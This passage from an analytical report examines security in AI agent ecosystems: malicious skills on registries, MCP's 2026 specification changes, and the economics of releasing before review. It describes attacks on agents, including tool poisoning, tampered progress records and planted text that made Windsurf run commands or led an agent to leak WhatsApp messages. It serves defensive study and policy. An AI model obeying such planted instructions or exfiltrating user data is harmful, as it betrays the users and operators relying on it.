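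### Removal, scanning and signing

Registries have removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported, though ten were still available when the team submitted its paper. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least eight malicious skills still on ClawHub when they published. Removing a skill from a registry also doesn't protect anyone who has already installed it.

By March 2026, several registries were scanning skills automatically. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that ClawHub used VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, and its own language-model scanner. Skills.sh, another large registry, displayed results from three outside companies. At the end of May, ClawHub was feeding the results of three scanners to a language model, which gave each skill a final verdict. Of 67,453 skills, it labelled 206 malicious and 25,504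 suspicious, so more than a third of the catalogue carried a warning, which gives users little help in choosing.

Scanners miss some malicious skills and flag many harmless ones, partly because reading a password can be theft in one skill and a necessary step in another.

Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the other two scanners caught 25% or less. The reviewers were looking for any concern that deserved a closer look, so the scanners may do better on outright malware. In November, Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 1,477 skills, many of which researchers had written for testing. The best scanner in use at a registry missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the benign ones.

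More context can reduce the false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, and compared each skill with the rest of its GitHub project. Only 15, or 0.52%, belonged to a project that looked suspicious. The comparison cost about one cent per skill, which a registry could afford. But the 0.52% covers only flagged skills, and the sample left out ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub project to compare. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

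The same team found a weakness that scanning a skill once can't address. Some registries send users to GitHub to download a skill instead of keeping their own copy. If the author has renamed their GitHub account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. This was possible for 121 skills, one of which people had downloaded 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the old account names so that nobody else could take them. ClawHub largely avoids the problem by hosting its own copies.

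Digital signatures would also help, because they let an agent check who published a skill and whether anyone has changed it since, but they would not stop an attacker from signing a malicious skill. At the end of May, signing at ClawHub was still a proposal.

Nobody has measured whether these steps reduced the share of malicious skills. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026, and their system rated 5.4% malicious or suspicious. This is close to the 5.2% with high-severity patterns in December 2025, before most of the scanning began. The two studies used different detectors and samples, so the similar rates don't show that scanning had no effect. About a third of the skills with signs of a threat in the 2026 study were hacking tools that their authors offered openly.

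### Skills in late 2026

By November 2026, SkillsMP listed more than four million skill files, and ClawHub was running scanners from NVIDIA and the Chinese technology company Tencent as well as its own. Yang and colleagues list SkillsMP as having no scanner, but Pandey and colleagues report that its documentation describes automatic scans when a user installs a skill.

Most of these skills show no visible sign that anyone has looked at them. In June, 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Skill authors also disclose little about what their skills can do. Of the 6,061 skills whose metadata Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 listed any pre-approved tools, and 59% of those 770 understated what the skill could do.

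The researchers in that study rated 1,621 skills as highly or critically exposed, based on how much they could reach and how independently they could act. Four in five of these showed no sign of malice. A benign skill can still become dangerous if someone tampers with software it relies on. Of the 2,871 skills that depended on outside software, 2,830 had at least one dependency with no fixed version, so an attacker who compromised that software could change what the skill does without touching the skill.

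## Attempts in 2026 to review agent protocols before release

In 2026, MCP's maintainers gave outsiders about ten weeks to examine a new version before its release. They locked the release candidate on 21 May and published the final specification, version 2026-07-28, on 28 July. They had given client and SDK developers 14 days for the previous version.

The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) described this time as a chance for SDK and client developers to test the changes on real workloads. The maintainers had not set it aside for security review, but security researchers could also study the candidate because it was public. It was the largest revision since MCP's launch.

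### What the stateless design changed

Under the 2025 version, a client began by exchanging introductory messages with a remote server. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. With session IDs, a company running several copies of the server had to send each client back to the same copy or keep a shared record of sessions.

The maintainers removed both the introductions and the session ID. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Engineers call this design stateless because the protocol no longer relies on the server storing information from earlier requests.

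The new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes session IDs, which an attacker could steal and use to impersonate a user. This security improvement was largely a by-product of making the protocol stateless, a proposal that dates to June 2025 according to Model Context Protocol. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) presents the change as a response to developers who wanted more reliable servers that could handle more traffic. An attacker may still be able to use stolen access tokens, which prove a user's permission and are separate from session IDs.

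Under another change, a server may show the user a prompt only while it is handling a request from that user's client. Earlier versions recommended this limit but did not require it, and a compromised server could show a prompt at any time.

Many servers still need information from earlier requests. A shopping server, for example, can create a basket and return its ID, which the model includes when it adds an item. If a tool needs the user's answer halfway through a job, the server sends the client the question and a record of its progress, and the client returns the record with the answer. In both cases, the server now depends on information that has passed through the client.

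### The issuer check

Clients must now check which authorization server sent a login code before they exchange it. This check is the IETF's defence against OAuth's mix-up attack, and the Model Context Protocol Blog described it in May as a measure that requires little effort.

The defence is still incomplete. Authorization servers *should* identify themselves, but clients don't yet have to reject a reply that omits the identity. If an honest server omits it, the client has nothing to compare, and the attack may still work. The maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject such replies. They probably waited because many existing servers don't send the identity, and clients that insisted on it couldn't have logged in.

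The maintainers also stopped clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. Neither measure required a new discovery. The issuer check had existed for more than two years when MCP launched, so a reviewer who knew OAuth could have recommended it for the first authorization framework in 2025.

### Akamai's analysis

On 25 June, 33 days before the final release, the web security and content delivery company Akamai published *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis of the candidate. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri (2026) credited the revision with reducing three older risks: stolen session IDs, unexpected prompts from servers and weak logins. The third improvement was not entirely new, because MCP's authorization framework had been based on OAuth 2.1 since March 2025.

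They also described five groups of new risks. The most important comes from the information that servers now send to clients. If a shopping server numbers its baskets in order, an attacker can guess another customer's basket ID. If the server accepts a progress record without checking it, an attacker can change the record.

An example in the maintainers' own May announcement shows how easy this could be. A server requests confirmation before deleting three files and attaches a progress record that looks like random characters. The record is only encoded in Base64, a common way of writing data as text, so anyone can decode it and read the step number and the file names, "a", "b" and "c". A malicious client could substitute other names, encode the record again and return it with the answer "yes". A server that accepted the record without checking it would delete whichever files the client had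 named, perhaps including another customer's.

The example was only meant to show the message format, and Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification warns developers to verify such records. It doesn't prescribe a method, so each developer has to choose one. A common choice is to attach a code that only the server can compute:

$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(u \,\|\, e \,\|\, s)$$

Here $s$ is the progress record, $u$ is the user's identity, $e$ is an expiry time and $k$ is a secret key shared by all copies of the server. HMAC is a standard function that turns these inputs into a short code, $t$. The server sends $s$, $e$ and $t$ to the client. When the client sends them back, the server recomputes the code for the user who is now logged in and rejects the request if the codes differ or the expiry time has passed. Without the key, a client can't alter the record or use someone else's. It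 can still send its own record twice before the expiry time unless the server keeps track of which records it has already accepted.

The other four groups also depend on how carefully developers build their servers and applications.

| Risk | How an attack or leak could happen | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| False metadata | A client adds a claim to its request, such as that the user is an administrator, and the server believes it | The server can take the user's permissions from the access token instead |
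| Misused headers | A request's header names a harmless tool while its body calls a dangerous one. A gateway approves the header, and the server runs the body | The candidate already required servers to reject requests whose header and body disagree |
| Misused headers | A developer copies a sensitive input, such as an API key, into a header that proxies and logs can read | The developer chooses which inputs to copy |
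| Malicious content in MCP Apps, the interactive panels that servers can display | An attacker saves a script through a tool, and it runs in a panel that another user opens | The application isolates the panel, but the script can still show fake prompts and steal data displayed there |
| Abandoned tasks | An attacker starts expensive jobs and disconnects, leaving the server to finish them | The server decides which calls become background tasks and can set quotas |

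Zavodchik and colleagues recommended cryptographic checks for both the false metadata and the progress records. A client's signature would prove only that the client wrote the claim, so it wouldn't help if the client was lying.

SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) repeated the warning about conflicting headers without mentioning that the candidate specification already had a rule against them. The attack remains possible where a developer omits the check, the kind of mistake that caused Heartbleed.

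The analysis reports no working attacks or tests of real servers, and Akamai used the same page to promote its products for securing MCP. It is useful as an account of what a careless developer could get wrong. Under a strict definition it is not a systematic review, because it covers only the revision's changes and sets out no method. If it counts as one, the revision's review delay is minus 33 days, meaning the review appeared 33 days before release. No outside review of the earlier AI interfaces appeared before their release.

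### From candidate to final version

The final version kept all the features that Zavodchik and colleagues had warned about. Their analysis may have influenced smaller details of wording, but the July announcement doesn't attribute any changes to Akamai. The clearest addition in that announcement is the formal retirement of an older way for clients to register with authorization servers, which falls outside Akamai's five groups.

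One reason is that Zavodchik and colleagues were writing for companies that use MCP. They advised security teams to distrust information from clients, sanitize anything displayed in a panel and limit background tasks, but they didn't ask the maintainers to change the specification. By contrast, the researchers who found the client impersonation attack in TLS 1.3 reported it to the working group while the mechanism was still a proposal.

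The maintainers had made some security decisions of their own before May. They removed the command that listed a server's background tasks because, without sessions, a server couldn't safely limit the list to one user's tasks. They also prohibited software from automatically fetching outside files mentioned in a tool's input format. But none of the changes in the May announcement restricted what a server could write in a tool's description, so tool poisoning was still possible.

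Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reported that all four of the main official SDKs supported the new version by the end of the first day. Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents did too, and customers such as Sentry and Linear adopted it right away. Under the new policy on retiring features, the maintainers must announce a feature's removal at least twelve months in advance. This protects developers from sudden changes but makes design mistakes slower to undo.

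### OX Security and commands that start local servers

In April 2026, before the candidate was ready, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* criticised the way MCP starts local servers. An application gives the SDK a command, and the SDK runs it on the same computer. The command is supposed to start an MCP server, but the SDK will also run other commands.

This is less dangerous when people choose commands for their own computers. But some AI products run on a company's machines and let customers add MCP servers through a web page. A customer could enter a command that gives them control of the company's machine. If the page doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it could do the same.

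OX Security ran commands on six live platforms this way. It also got a test submission into nine of eleven MCP registries and showed that planted text could make the code editor Windsurf run an attacker's command without any action from the user. Of the ten entries on its list of affected products, only three had patches at the time. The company's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is much less certain, since it counted only about 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

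According to OX Security, Anthropic called this behaviour expected and declined to change it, because developers are responsible for checking what they pass to the SDK. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic as saying "we believe that this design does represent a secure default."

Anthropic has a reasonable case. A function for starting programs has to run the command it receives, and the most serious attacks needed an application that let strangers supply that command. In 2025, the maintainers had also adopted a proposal on what clients must do when installing local servers. But many developers made the same mistake, so the SDK's design probably contributed to it.

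OX Security wanted the official SDKs to run only approved commands, or only commands declared in a manifest. It claimed that either change would instantly protect every project built on the SDKs. There is reason to doubt this, because one product on OX's own list of flaws, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands. Attackers could get around it by adding arguments to npx or npm, two standard tools for installing and running software. Permitting npx does little good if it can then run something harmful, but blocking it would break many legitimate servers.

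Responsibility for MCP had also become less clear. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic had donated the protocol in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OX Security contacted Anthropic in January 2026 and still described the company as MCP's maintainer. MCP's co-creator remained a lead maintainer, but Anthropic no longer owned the specification.

### The NSA's guidance

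The US National Security Agency (NSA) released its own guidance one day before the maintainers locked the candidate, according to an NSA press release (2026). By then, MCP had been public for almost eighteen months. The guidance, titled *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, concludes that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. It compares MCP with early web protocols, which were also flexible and left many details undefined.

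The NSA mainly complains that MCP leaves too many protections to developers. Logins are optional, servers can change what they do after a user has approved them, and the specification doesn't require access tokens to expire. Many implementations keep poor records or none, which makes attacks hard to investigate. The NSA recommends isolating tools from the rest of the computer, signing sensitive messages, adding expiry times and scanning company networks for exposed servers.

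The NSA's guidance is a government advisory that reports no new tests and takes most of its evidence from earlier research. In one example, researchers connected an agent to WhatsApp and to a malicious MCP server. The server first offered a harmless tool description, then replaced it after the second use with instructions that led the agent to reveal the user's messages.

The guidance was based on the November 2025 specification, and the candidate addressed some of the guidance's concerns a day later. It eliminated the problem of stolen session IDs and removed much of servers' ability to make requests of clients. Other criticisms still applied. The May announcement contained no requirement that users reapprove a tool after its description changed, although Invariant Labs had described that problem in April 2025.

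Outside groups had published broad reviews of the older design before May. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sorts threats into numbered categories, including weak logins, missing access controls and failure to separate instructions from other input. The maintainers could have checked the candidate against that list.

### How a proposal gets into MCP

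Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a significant change begins as a Specification Enhancement Proposal, or SEP. In late 2026 the process for a new protocol feature works as follows:

1. The author persuades one of the project's working groups to sponsor the proposal and builds a prototype that reviewers can run.
2. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments.
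3. The author writes the specification text and finishes a reference implementation.
4. Someone writes a conformance test, which checks whether software follows the new rules, and the reference implementation has to pass it.
5. The sponsor confirms that everything is complete and marks the proposal as final.

Every proposal must also include a section on security implications, even if there are none. The core maintainers judge a proposal by its prototype, benefit to users, community support, and fit with MCP's plans and design principles. Security isn't a separate criterion, and the guidelines don't require an independent security review at any step.

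The security section of a protocol proposal can be very short. Model Context Protocol's *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (2025), which covers how to submit proposals, states that it raises no new security considerations beyond ordinary code review. All eight core maintainers voted for it. The statement is reasonable for a procedural change, but the Heartbeat extension's specification had said much the same about a change to TLS.

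MCP's process is stricter than the IETF's in one respect. The IETF doesn't normally require a working implementation before it publishes a proposed standard, whereas MCP now requires both an implementation and a test. The author has to link every "MUST" and "SHOULD" in a proposal to a check or explain why there isn't one.

A conformance test might have caught Heartbleed, because OpenSSL broke a rule already in the specification. But it can't show that the rules themselves are unsafe, as OAuth's were before the issuer check was added.

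MCP has specialists who could look for design flaws. Its Security Interest Group examines reported threats and security-related proposals, then passes them to the responsible working group, according to Model Context Protocol. The group is also developing a shared threat model. It meets monthly, and anyone can join. Its role resembles that of the TLS working group's triage team, but its members don't have to be experts, and a proposal can become final without a report from them.

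The IETF's security directorate can't block a draft either, but it reports to people who can. MCP could adopt something like the W3C's wide-review rule by requiring a written opinion from the Security Interest Group before the core maintainers vote. This might delay some proposals by several weeks because meetings are monthly.

The group is still discussing what should happen when a server changes its tools after approval. The change could count as an ordinary update, require new approval or be treated as a security incident.

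### Two freezes before each release

On 11 November 2026, the MCP maintainers announced that they plan to publish a new version every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

| Time before release | Stage | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months | Planning begins | Everything |
| Six months | Core maintainers begin reviewing proposals | Everything under review |
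| Two and a half months | Soft freeze | Fixes and clarifications to proposals already included |
| One and a half months | Test versions of the main SDKs | The same |
| One month | Hard freeze | Critical security fixes and other defects serious enough to block the release, if the core maintainers approve them in a full vote |

Outsiders will have about two and a half months to study a nearly fixed text, slightly longer than in 2026. They'll also be able to try it in working software before release. The hard freeze makes an explicit exception for security, so the maintainers won't have to publish a version with a critical flaw just because the deadline has passed.

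A flaw in the basic design would be harder to fix, since the rules prohibit substantial redesigns after the soft freeze. Researchers will have more influence if they study proposals during the three and a half months before the freeze. All the proposals are public, but following dozens of changing documents takes more work than reading one release candidate. Researchers who analysed the drafts of TLS 1.3 had the same difficulty.

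The schedule sets out specific jobs for SDK maintainers and application developers before release, but none for security reviewers. A proposal that isn't ready will wait for a later version. That should help reviewers who find a serious problem early, because postponing one feature won't delay the whole specification.

### Skills delivered through MCP

The maintainers can also publish extensions between versions of the specification. One lets an MCP server supply agent skills, so a company offering a tool can also provide instructions for using it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the extension treats skills as "resources", an existing MCP feature for read-only material such as documents.

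An interest group began discussing the idea on 1 February 2026 and became a formal working group on 16 April, according to Arcade, a company that makes software for connecting agents to tools. By then, researchers had published two large studies of dangerous skills. The group therefore knew about the main threats before it submitted its proposal, unlike the designers of the original skill format.

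The working group's conformance tests were ready on 11 September, and the proposal became final two days later. On 27 November, Smith (2026) reported in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* that Anthropic was letting tool builders deliver instructions with their integrations.

A skill that comes directly from a tool's maker bypasses the public registries where attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, but it may also bypass the scanners those registries now run. If the maker's server is malicious, or an attacker takes it over, the agent could receive harmful instructions from a source its user already trusts.

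The group's published goals are a specification, working implementations, and servers and clients that load skills consistently. They don't include a security review. The group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, also prevents it from requiring particular behaviour from clients. It can recommend, for example, that an application show users a new skill before loading it, but the developer decides whether to do so.

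### The IETF, the W3C and NIST

MCP already uses several standards from the older bodies. The issuer check comes from the IETF, and the labels MCP uses to trace a request through several systems come from the W3C. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), the August plan for the next versions, also includes an IETF method called DPoP. It requires a client to prove that it holds a secret key when it uses an access token, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

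The IETF and W3C reviewed the standards that MCP combines, but those reviews don't cover the combinations, and most were written for a different setting. For instance, MCP's login system relies on a person approving access in a browser, while companies increasingly want agents to work when the user isn't there. MCP's maintainers have made supporting this a priority.

In 2025, engineers began posting Internet-Drafts to the IETF on how agents should communicate and identify themselves. Anyone can post a draft, and posting one doesn't trigger a security review. The IETF's security directorate normally looks at a draft near the end of the process, when companies may already have been using the protocol for years.

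A W3C community group has been developing WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. An airline's page could provide a flight search tool, for example, so the agent wouldn't have to find and click the right boxes. Google made an early version available for testing in Chrome in February 2026. Community groups can publish drafts without wide review, so developers could try WebMCP before that review took place. Each website supplies its own tool descriptions, so a malicious site could attempt tool poisoning.

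In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public for information about the security of AI agents, and the following month it launched an initiative on agent standards. Private companies generally don't have to follow its guidance, and they don't need its approval before releasing a protocol.

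## Why release keeps coming first: the incentives

The table brings together the five dates for each interface. A dash marks a date that the evidence doesn't settle.

| | Release | First disclosure | First systematic review | Wide adoption | First fix | Review delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | By 15 May 2023 | 19 September 2023 | From 12 May 2023 | By 21 December 2023, partial | 180 days |
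| Operator | 23 January 2025 | February 2025 | 23 January 2025, by OpenAI | – | About two weeks after the first private report | None |
| Comet | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | By 20 February 2026 | – | By 27 July 2025, incomplete | Up to about 7 months |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025, by Anthropic | 26 August 2025, by Anthropic | 2026, on every paid plan | Before release, partial | None |
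| MCP | 25 November 2024 | By 1 April 2025 | End of March 2025 | From 26 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 for logins; none in 2025 for tool poisoning | About four months |
| Agent skills | 16 October 2025 | By the end of October 2025 | 15 January 2026 | From late January 2026 | By March 2026, scanning at registries | 91 days |

In every row, the public could use the interface before any outsider had published a systematic review. OpenAI and Anthropic published attack rates for their browsing agents on the day of release, while MCP and skills came with written warnings. A good explanation has to account for this difference as well as the delays.

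### Vendors and the price of waiting

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. When a US customer disputed a cash machine transaction, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, so banks had a reason to protect their machines. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered much more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks did.

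Software markets also reward speed. Anderson points out that a program becomes more valuable as more people use it, that extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and that switching is expensive for customers. These conditions tend to produce one dominant firm, so vendors want to enter the market early. Anderson considers "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" a perfectly rational approach in many such markets.

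A platform's owner also has to attract developers, because their applications bring in users. Mandatory security makes developers' work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why early versions of Windows had little security, or security that applications could easily bypass.

MCP fits Anderson's explanation well. Its logins are optional, its human approval step is only a recommendation, and developers built thousands of servers in four months. The maintainers' case for starting small would also explain optional logins at launch, but the two explanations differ on what should happen once a need is obvious. Within four months, the maintainers added the login framework that developers wanted, but the May 2026 release candidate still didn't require users to approve a changed tool description. Requiring approval would have made extra work for developers, so its absence favours Anderson's explanation.

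*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents a mathematical model of a firm with no competitors that chooses when to release its software and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. Copying the program or a patch costs the firm effectively nothing, so patching costs about the same for a thousand users as for a million. This gives the firm a reason to release a buggier product early and repair it later, when the market is larger. A maker of physical goods lacks this advantage because it pays for each repair separately.

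The model's other main result counts against critics of early release. The monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it can't charge users for the full benefit of getting the product sooner. In a working paper with the same title, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) found that when two firms compete, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invests more in patching.

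A simpler calculation shows what a vendor weighs when it considers a review before release. Let $H$ be the expected harm that the review would prevent and $s$ the share of that harm the vendor would bear, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. Let $T$ be the length of the review in weeks and $\pi$ the profit the vendor loses for each week it waits. Leaving aside the reviewers' fees, the vendor delays only if

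$$sH > \pi T$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a release for a four-week review would prevent 20 million dollars of harm but cost the vendor 2 million dollars in profit each week. If the vendor bears 10% of the harm, the review would save it 2 million dollars and cost it 8 million, so it releases at once. The vendor would have to bear more than 40% of the harm before waiting saved it money.

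The best choice for society depends on what users lose by waiting. If they lose another 1 million dollars a week, the total cost of the delay is 12 million, which is less than the harm it prevents. If they lose 4 million a week, the total is 24 million, and an immediate release is better. Competition also separates the vendor's interest from society's, because the vendor counts all the profit it loses to a rival as a cost, although much of that profit has only moved to another company.

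This calculation suggests that vendors would wait longer if they bore more of the harm, but *Patching the Cloud*, a study of software that vendors run on their own servers, casts doubt on that. In its model, these vendors bear more of the cost of defects than vendors whose customers run the software themselves, yet they still do best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them. Most AI products run on the vendor's servers, so making AI companies pay for more of the damage might not delay their launches by much.

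OpenAI reportedly delayed Operator even though Anthropic's computer use was already public, so competition doesn't always force an early release. Operator acted in people's own accounts under OpenAI's name, so OpenAI could expect the blame for a theft. Responsibility is harder to assign when a stranger's MCP server steals a file through Cursor. The user might blame the server's author, Cursor, Anthropic or nobody. Anthropic replied to OX Security that developers must check the commands they pass to MCP's SDKs. That may be reasonable, but it also means a low $s$ for Anthropic, the company best placed to change the SDKs.

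### Who reviews a shared protocol

A review of a shared specification helps every company that uses it, whoever pays. Suppose a review of MCP costs $300,000 and would save each of 50 companies $40,000. The companies would save $2 million in total, but no single company would spend $300,000 to save $40,000, and each would prefer that another company paid.

Economists have described the same problem with ordinary computers. Anderson suggests people might happily spend a hundred dollars protecting their own machine, but hardly one dollar stopping criminals from using it to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics* compares an insecure computer to a coal fire, because in both cases the owner bears only part of the harm.

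This explains only part of MCP's history. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are each large enough that a review could easily have been worth the money. They announced support within about two weeks of each other, which looks more like the competitive rush in the 2003 model. For FAPI 2.0, the OpenID Foundation avoided the problem by inviting one university team to analyse the draft for everyone, and the Agentic AI Foundation could do the same for MCP.

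Skill registries are a clearer case of harm falling on other people. A registry benefits from listing more skills and loses little when one of them steals someone's password. Cost does little to explain the lack of checks. Holzbauer and colleagues' GitHub comparison cost a cent per skill, and at that rate SkillsMP could have checked all 73,193 skills in its January 2026 collection for about $730. Human review of the suspicious ones would have cost more, but registries found the resources to scan skills after attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious ones.

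### Buyers who can't see the difference

Anderson uses economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market to explain why customers don't reward the safer product. The market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't, so buyers offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, and when buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

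Someone choosing a browsing agent is in a similar position to a buyer in Akerlof's car market. They can compare price and speed, but they can't easily find out what each agent will do with a hostile email. The market for browsing agents is not as bad as Akerlof's, though, because a company with a safer product could publish its test results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Publishing safety test results can also hurt a company. When Anthropic reported that 11.2% of attacks still worked on Claude for Chrome, Willison called the figure catastrophic. In September 2025, a careful buyer would have found a failure rate for Claude and none for Comet, because the Trail of Bits audit was still unpublished. Brave's disclosure would have warned that buyer about Comet, but Brave was a competitor, and Perplexity had no say in the disclosure.

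Outside evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson doubted that it worked when the vendor paid. Under the Orange Book standard, the US government had itself evaluated the systems it relied on. A later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, made the vendor pay a commercial laboratory instead. Vendors could choose the laboratory that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. Licensing was supposed to keep laboratories honest, but Anderson had found the results unsatisfactory in each of about half a dozen disputes. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, so this evidence doesn't show how often evaluations failed.

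Trail of Bits clearly didn't give Perplexity an easy ride, so a vendor's money doesn't always buy a lenient audit.

### What researchers get paid to find

Clark and colleagues use "honeymoon" to mean the time between a new release and the first report of an exploitable flaw in it. At the median, the honeymoon lasted 1.54 times as long as the wait between the first flaw and the second, and 1.8 times as long for major releases. This is surprising because a new release has the most bugs, and the ones that are easiest to find should turn up quickly.

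About 77% of the first flaws found also affected earlier versions of the same software, so people had missed them for at least one full version. This fits their explanation that attackers' familiarity with a system matters most. They also suggest that a first flaw may draw other attackers to the same product. They didn't measure what anyone earned from finding flaws, so their study can't show that researchers' rewards cause the delay.

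Clark and colleagues argue that a stable new release can have a honeymoon period regardless of its maker's security practices. This helps careless vendors. In the first few months, when vendors compete for early users, a product that nobody reviewed may look as safe as one that experts examined carefully.

AI interfaces offer a rough test of whether attention matters as well as familiarity. Many researchers knew prompt injection well by the time MCP launched, so familiarity alone would predict an early disclosure. Yet Invariant Labs published its post 127 days after launch, and only six days after OpenAI adopted the protocol. People posted attacks on Atlas, a consumer product from a famous company, within two days of its release. Skills are a counterexample, because researchers demonstrated an attack within about two weeks, long before most of the growth. Popularity seems to attract researchers,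 but some begin work before a product is popular. Conferences also accepted papers on TLS 1.3 drafts before its release, though TLS was already important.

Companies can influence what researchers look for by paying for reports of flaws. OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, 19 days after it announced plugins. Paganini (2023) reported that the programme covered OpenAI's own plugins but not other developers'. TechTarget quoted another rule, which excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. OpenAI's reason was that bounties suit separate bugs, not problems with a model's behaviour. Under these rules, a researcher who used planted text to steal data through another developer's plugin couldn't have been confident of a reward.

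OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty programme on 25 March 2026, three years and two days after announcing plugins. It pays for reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. Jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's own restrictions, remain outside the programme. Tests that involve MCP must comply with other companies' terms of service.

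An attack must also work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes some attacks that would be useful to a criminal. If an attack works on 10% of attempts and the attacker sends the same person ten emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

assuming that the agent reads all ten and that each attempt is independent.

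Google's AI bug bounty programme excluded prompt injections but covered attacks that changed a victim's account or leaked their data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In practice, Google pays for a prompt injection only if it causes that kind of harm.

*Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* includes, as qualifying examples, planted text that gets Google Home to unlock a door and an injection that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. Google's earlier criteria (Google, 2023) excluded issues the company already knew about. This is normal for a bounty, but it gives researchers little reason to examine a known weakness more thoroughly.

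Bug bounties now cover serious prompt injection, but they are still a poor way to pay for a systematic review because they mostly reward working attacks. OpenAI, for example, declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a complete attack, although the design problem they described would remain after any particular attack was blocked.

### The case for releasing first

Early release may be the right choice even for a vendor that cares about security. August and Niculescu (2013) explain that a firm that releases earlier can find and fix bugs more cheaply, because customers' computers report errors back to it. They cite Microsoft, which credited error reports with helping it eliminate more than half of the errors in Office XP by the second service pack. Early release also gets the product to people sooner and gives it longer on the market before it becomes outdated. These benefits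 have to outweigh the disadvantage to customers of using a lower-quality product in the meantime.

Anderson gives a statistical reason why reviewers can't find everything first. In his example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1%, so the defender has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times as much testing.) On these assumptions, delaying release by a month for more testing would barely reduce the risk.

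A second argument is that early reviews go out of date. Researchers complained that TLS 1.3's drafts changed so quickly that their analyses stayed current for only months. MCP's maintainers added a feature for combining requests in March 2025 and removed it in June, so a review of it in April would have been wasted effort. A measured attack rate can also become obsolete when a company replaces its model.

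The third argument is specific to AI. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a company that waited for one might never release an agent. Reviewers would keep reporting the same weakness, and users would go without a product that many of them want.

The record partly supports the first argument. Rehberger found an attack on Operator that OpenAI's testers had missed. Companies put MCP behind web pages where strangers could supply commands, a use that its designers may not have expected. But most of the central weaknesses in the table were old. Researchers had described indirect prompt injection before OpenAI announced plugins, and the mechanism behind tool poisoning before MCP launched, so discovering them did not require millions of users.

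Vendors also can't learn from users unless those users notice that something has gone wrong. When Office crashed, the user saw it and the software could report the error. After a successful prompt injection, the user may see an ordinary-looking summary while the agent sends their email to a stranger. Vendors can learn from researchers who attack a released product, but they could give the same researchers access before release.

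Anderson's arithmetic is strongest against searching for bugs one at a time. He notes two ways to avoid this problem. A single change may remove many bugs at once, or designers can make the critical part of a system small enough to check fully. Google's lists of permitted websites and Trail of Bits' proposed limits on browsing agents are attempts at the first. A reviewer can recommend changes like these from a design document, before attackers have found any bugs.

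Whether early reviews go out of date depends on what the reviewers examined. Anthropic needed to revise its November 2025 attack rates once it had a harder test. Findings about design lasted much longer. The plugin study was still relevant to custom GPTs, and a reader in 2024 could have applied it to MCP. The fix that followed the Tamarin analysis stayed in TLS 1.3's design.

The argument that some flaws can't be fixed is the most persuasive for browsing agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested theirs, knew that some attacks still worked, and could reasonably conclude that a longer review wouldn't change this. They used what they had learned to restrict the products. Perplexity's Comet is a weaker example, because Brave soon found an attack closely related to those Perplexity's auditors had reported.

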